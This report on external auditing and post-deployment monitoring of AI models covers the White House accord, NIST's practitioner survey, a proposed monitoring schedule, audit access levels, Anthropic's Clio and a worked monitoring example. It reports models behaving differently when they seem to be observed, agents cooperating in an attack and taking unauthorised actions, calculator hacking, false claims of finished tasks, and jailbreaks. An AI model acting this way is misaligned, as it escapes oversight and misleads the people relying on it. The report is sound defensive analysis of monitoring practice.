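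Models might behave differently for embedded evaluators. In August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when users seemed to work at AI laboratories, the models gave more cautious answers and their reasoning was longer and more critical. An evaluator using a company account could therefore see somewhat better behaviour than a customer would. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to notice.

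Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not help people anticipate new problems. Real conversations show what a model is already doing, and invented scenarios can complement them by showing what it might do in a new situation.

The promise also depends on the companies' goodwill, because a company that dislikes a finding can end the arrangement and no regulator can fine it for doing so. Outsiders can judge how seriously the companies take the promise once they name the evaluators, publish the terms of access and release a first report that includes an unfavourable finding.

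### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, some of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks they find, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response.

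The accord extends outside review to companies that had not committed to it, and it applies without waiting for Congress. Boards can also act on a finding faster than a court can. But the accord has no penalties, and it lets the companies decide what counts as an adequate examination.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out more than a month later that the accord still did not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both claim to have kept the commitment after assessments of very different quality. One might give evaluators months of access to its models and staff, while the other might hire the firm that had designed its controls to review a few of them. AB 1405 would forbid the second arrangement for audits it covers, but the accord does not.

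Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements. But the omission she describes is real, and her proposals would also apply to firms like her own. They include minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work.

Desai's main example of progress since the accord is a service announced by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and a company called AIUC. It combines an established examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents. It repeats the tests every quarter, which suits a changing product better than an annual audit does. But buying the service is voluntary, and Desai does not present it as a way of enforcing the accord.

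### Researchers who test without an invitation

Researchers who test a private model without an invitation need an account, which the provider can close. Safety research also tends to look like misuse. To check whether a jailbreak still works, a researcher has to send the kind of request that the provider's filters are meant to block, which may break the terms of service.

State laws that protect people who reveal safety problems mainly cover employees. In Illinois, if an employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical incidents tells officials about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. California protects employees as well, while the RAISE Act has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These protections don't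 cover a university researcher whose account a company closes after the researcher publishes a paper that embarrasses it.

The Illinois act lets members of the public report incidents. The state must create a way for them to do so, but officials only have to review reports from developers. A researcher who discovers a serious weakness before anyone exploits it will usually have no incident to report, because three of the four categories of incident require actual harm.

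The EU Code comes closest to a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. Signatories agree not to take legal or technical retaliation, such as suing or closing accounts, against independent evaluators for their assessments or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The promise covers only evaluators to whom the developer has given access under the Code, so it offers little to those who were turned away or never applied.

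## What outside monitoring must cover

In 2025, CAISI asked practitioners what makes AI systems hard to monitor once people are using them. Rao and colleagues published the responses in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report lists the problems but leaves open how often to monitor a system and what should lead to a new evaluation. The failures of GPT-4o, Claude's servers and OpenAI's agents suggest some answers.

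### What practitioners told NIST

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops in April and May 2025. The first had 33 federal staff, the second 26 outside experts, and the third 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted statements from the workshops and passages from the papers into six categories.

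| Category | Question | One of the reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No agreed baseline for deciding that it has got worse |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Little research on how users and systems influence each other |
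| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Little checking for breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no incident report captures it |

Other problems affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards, companies share little information about incidents, and monitoring costs money and can expose private data.

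A survey like this can show that specialists in different jobs run into a problem, but not how common or serious it is. More than half of the people at the largest workshop were academic researchers, and the organisers relied on notes instead of recordings. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the difference could also reflect who attended. Their literature review stops at June 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face.

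### A monitoring specification

The next table lists proposed measurements, how often to take them, and when to act on the results. The intervals and thresholds are judgments, because no study has established the right ones.

| What to monitor | Measurement | Data and access | How often | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Record of changes to weights, system prompt, tools, filters and serving software; identity test from outside | Developer's change log; customer account | At every change; identity test every hour | Lasting change missing from the log: safety comparison, then a new audit if the result is worse |
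| Prevalence of known faults | Share of replies with each fault | Random sample of production traffic; people to check the grader | Daily for two weeks after an update, then weekly | Rise confirmed by a second sample: new audit. Rise above a limit set in advance: rollback |
| New faults | Search for patterns that are on nobody's list | Production traffic, grouped by content; complaints from users and staff | Daily for two weeks after an update, then weekly | Ten confirmed cases of one pattern: new audit |
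| Rare severe failures | Search for warning signs; attempts to provoke the failure | All traffic; a test version without filters | Search continuously; attempts before each release and every three months | One confirmed case: switch off the feature or roll back, then audit |
| Misuse | Success rate of current jailbreaks; signs of coordinated accounts | Live service; a test version without filters; account records | Weekly, and whenever a new jailbreak circulates | Jailbreak that repeatedly obtains seriously harmful help: fix the filters, then audit |
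| Agents' actions | Share of tasks with actions the user did not authorise; messages between agents | Logs that agents cannot alter, including logs of internal use | Continuously | Unauthorised access to an outside system: stop the agents, then audit |
| Harm to users | Distress, dependence or injury, during and after long conversations | Reports from users, families and doctors; whole conversations, with consent | Serious reports on the same day; user survey every three months | Serious injury with a plausible link to the model: new audit |
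| Modified copies | Safety tests of widely used fine-tuned versions | Public weights; for private models, access to customers' versions | Monthly | Copy without working safeguards: warn its hosts and users, then audit how easily the original loses them |

A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so it is no use against a new jailbreak that works equally well on both versions.

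For rare severe failures, waiting for a statistically significant rise would take too long. If an update doubled a failure's rate from one to two in ten million conversations, a monitor would need about 235 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the formula used earlier for safety comparisons. A single confirmed case should therefore be enough to act. For new faults, the threshold of ten cases is the number Williams and colleagues assumed an audit needs to spot a pattern.

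Monitoring for misuse should start from a written list of the ways people might misuse the system. Most organisations do not compile such a list systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

An outsider with only a customer account can run identity tests and try known jailbreaks. Outsiders can also test public copies of open-weight models and collect reports from users, as the New York Times did. Measuring prevalence, searching for new faults and checking what agents did all require the developer's records.

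### Why black-box access may not be enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that prompts and replies alone are a poor basis for an audit. No one can test every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. If a request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

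White-box access allows other tests. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model tailors its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Black-box access only lets the auditor hold sample conversations and look for signs of this, while white-box access also lets them train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot tailor its answers to them. A successful classifier would prove little, since a model can represent a user's politics without pandering to them.

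Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. This information helps an auditor choose tests and trace a fault to its source, and the savings from a simpler pipeline depend on it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit because such access provides direct evidence of how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. In AuditBench, most white-box tools helped the investigator less than well-organised prompting did, which is also a reason for some caution about these tools. But an auditor with white-box access can still use prompts, so the results are a reason to choose tools carefully rather than to refuse access.

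Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- **Technical.** The auditor runs analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Alternatively, the auditor prepares tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs them on the real ones.
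- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
- **Legal.** Contracts and law impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

An interface of the first kind is hard to design, because some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also note that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit employees.

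None of these measures settles how to share production traffic, which contains users' secrets as well as the company's.

### How Clio analyses conversations without showing them

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works as follows:

1. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio also records attributes such as the language and the number of messages.
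2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description still contains private information.
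6. Claude arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can explore on a map.

Suppose a nurse pastes her CV into a chat and asks for help applying to a small clinic. The summary might include only that a user wants to improve a job application. It would be grouped with thousands of similar summaries, and an analyst would see the group's title and size but not the name of the nurse or the clinic.

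To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacture, it was right 84% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues think part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations for the test. People also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

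To test Clio's privacy protections, Tamkin and colleagues examined 5,000 real conversations. About 10% contained private information, but the researchers found none in Clio's final descriptions. A language model made these judgments, and Clio does not mathematically guarantee privacy.

The privacy result also does not apply to Anthropic's safety investigations. For these, Clio skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Staff needed that link when they banned a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to produce search-engine spam. Each conversation looked harmless, and only the similarity between accounts revealed the network.

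Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flagged harmless discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and is unsuitable for finding rare behaviours. The minimum group size makes this worse. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. With a minimum of 50 conversations per group, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain too few cases to form a group, even if they were all grouped together. A sample of one million would contain about 350 cases. The summaries would also have to describe what the model did, because the hacking would not appear in a summary of the user's request.

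### Later systems, and whether an outsider could run one

Rao and colleagues cite a study of user data by Chatterji and colleagues as another example of publishing aggregated results. They contrast these systems with one by Sharma and colleagues, which is meant to run entirely inside a developer or deployer and relies on other privacy safeguards.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. The minimum number of accounts per group is one possible weakness, because it protects a user less if an attacker controls most of the other accounts. Before publishing such summaries, a developer should therefore have outsiders attack the system instead of relying only on a check for names and addresses.

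An outsider can already run this kind of analysis on public conversations. Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to WildChat and estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. The main obstacle is access to current traffic. Instead of sharing that traffic, a developer could run the analysis on its own servers, using questions written by an outside monitor, and return only the group descriptions and counts.

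The monitor would then need a way to check the results. It could open 100 accounts, hold conversations from them about an unusual invented subject, and see whether a matching group appears in the results. If the developer did not know the subject, it could not easily make sure that this group was included. The test would show whether the system can find a pattern of that size, but not whether the developer had removed an embarrassing group.

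### Whether monitoring can ever stop

Some researchers ask when a developer may stop re-evaluating a model. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof relevant to this question. In it, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden requests) can withstand every attack.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. His proof concerns the length of the computer programs that could output a given prompt:

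1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so some of them can come only from programs longer than n bits.
2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof that some particular prompt x is one of these.
3. A program could then try every prompt and every proof until it found such an x, and output it. This program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ n bits to store n.
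4. If n is 1,000,000 and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long. It is far shorter than n but outputs x, which contradicts what the checker verified.

The checker therefore can't verify this fact for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

The theorem is weaker than NIST's announcement suggests, because it concerns a checker's inability to verify a fact about program length, not harm. The theorem would still hold for a filter that stopped every attack by blocking every prompt. To conclude that some attack always gets through, we would also need to show that any system that answers useful questions must let some harmful ones past.

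Vassilev's practical arguments are a better reason to keep monitoring. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording alone may not show which. He also cites experiments from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on agents nearly always succeeded.

He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. A monitor could track progress by recording how many hours skilled testers need to find each new jailbreak. If the time falls from 200 hours to 20, the defences are getting weaker relative to the attackers, even if the model has not changed.

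### One update over a month

A hypothetical chatbot handles two million conversations a day. An update gives it new weights and a tool for sending email. The developer keeps a random 5% of users on the old version for a month to distinguish changes in the model from changes in what people ask. An outside monitor has a customer account, the change log, and the results of the developer's analyses, but cannot read users' conversations.

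| Day | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The identity test detects a change, and the log lists the update | Continue with the planned checks |
| 1 | In 60 of one million sampled conversations, the chatbot emailed someone whom the user had mentioned but had not asked it to contact | Switch off the email tool, then audit |
| 2 | The chatbot falsely claimed to have finished a task in 100 of 50,000 replies from the old version and 140 of 50,000 from the new one | Repeat with fresh samples |
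| 3 | The new counts are 100 and 145 | Audit this fault |
| 20 | A new jailbreak works on 13 of 50 dangerous requests with the old version and 14 of 50 with the new one | Update the filters, then audit |
| 26 | The identity test detects a change that is not in the log | Run a safety comparison |

After the monitor reports the emails, the developer searches its complete log for the first day and finds that 118 of the chatbot's 40,000 emails were unauthorised. If the developer had analysed the conversations only once a week, the chatbot would have sent more than 800 unauthorised emails by the time anyone noticed. Switching off the tool stops the emails without withdrawing the new weights.

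Even daily analysis could have missed the problem on the first day. If the system discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations and the sample is expected to contain 60 cases, there is about an 8% chance that it will contain fewer than 50. Checking the tool log to compare each recipient with the user's instructions would not have this weakness.

The rate of false claims rose by 0.08 percentage points in the first comparison (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.14) and by 0.09 points in the second (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.15). The developer had set the limit for a rollback at 0.2 points, so the result calls for an audit but not a rollback.

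People also check 1,000 of the new version's replies that the grader passed, and they find one false claim. This suggests that the grader missed about 50 false claims in the first sample, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from one to 280, so the monitor can't state the true rate with any confidence. The comparison between versions is still useful if the grader misses about the same share in both. Confirming this requires a similar check of the old version's replies.

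Rolling back would not stop the jailbreak, because the old version is about equally vulnerable. After the developer updates the filters, the jailbreak fails on all 50 requests. Up to about 6% of similar requests could still succeed, and attackers will probably vary the wording, so the weekly tests continue.

The unlogged change on day 26 turns out to be a correction to the serving software. After the filter update, the monitor had run 2,300 safety prompts and received 24 unsafe answers. It repeats the prompts and receives 26, too small an increase to be evidence of a decline in safety. The developer corrects the log, and no new audit is necessary.

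The developer searches the new version's 57 million conversations over 30 days for one kind of severe failure and finds no confirmed case. If the search catches only half of such failures, the true rate could still be about six a month. The monitor also has little information about emotional dependence, because the first user survey is two months away.
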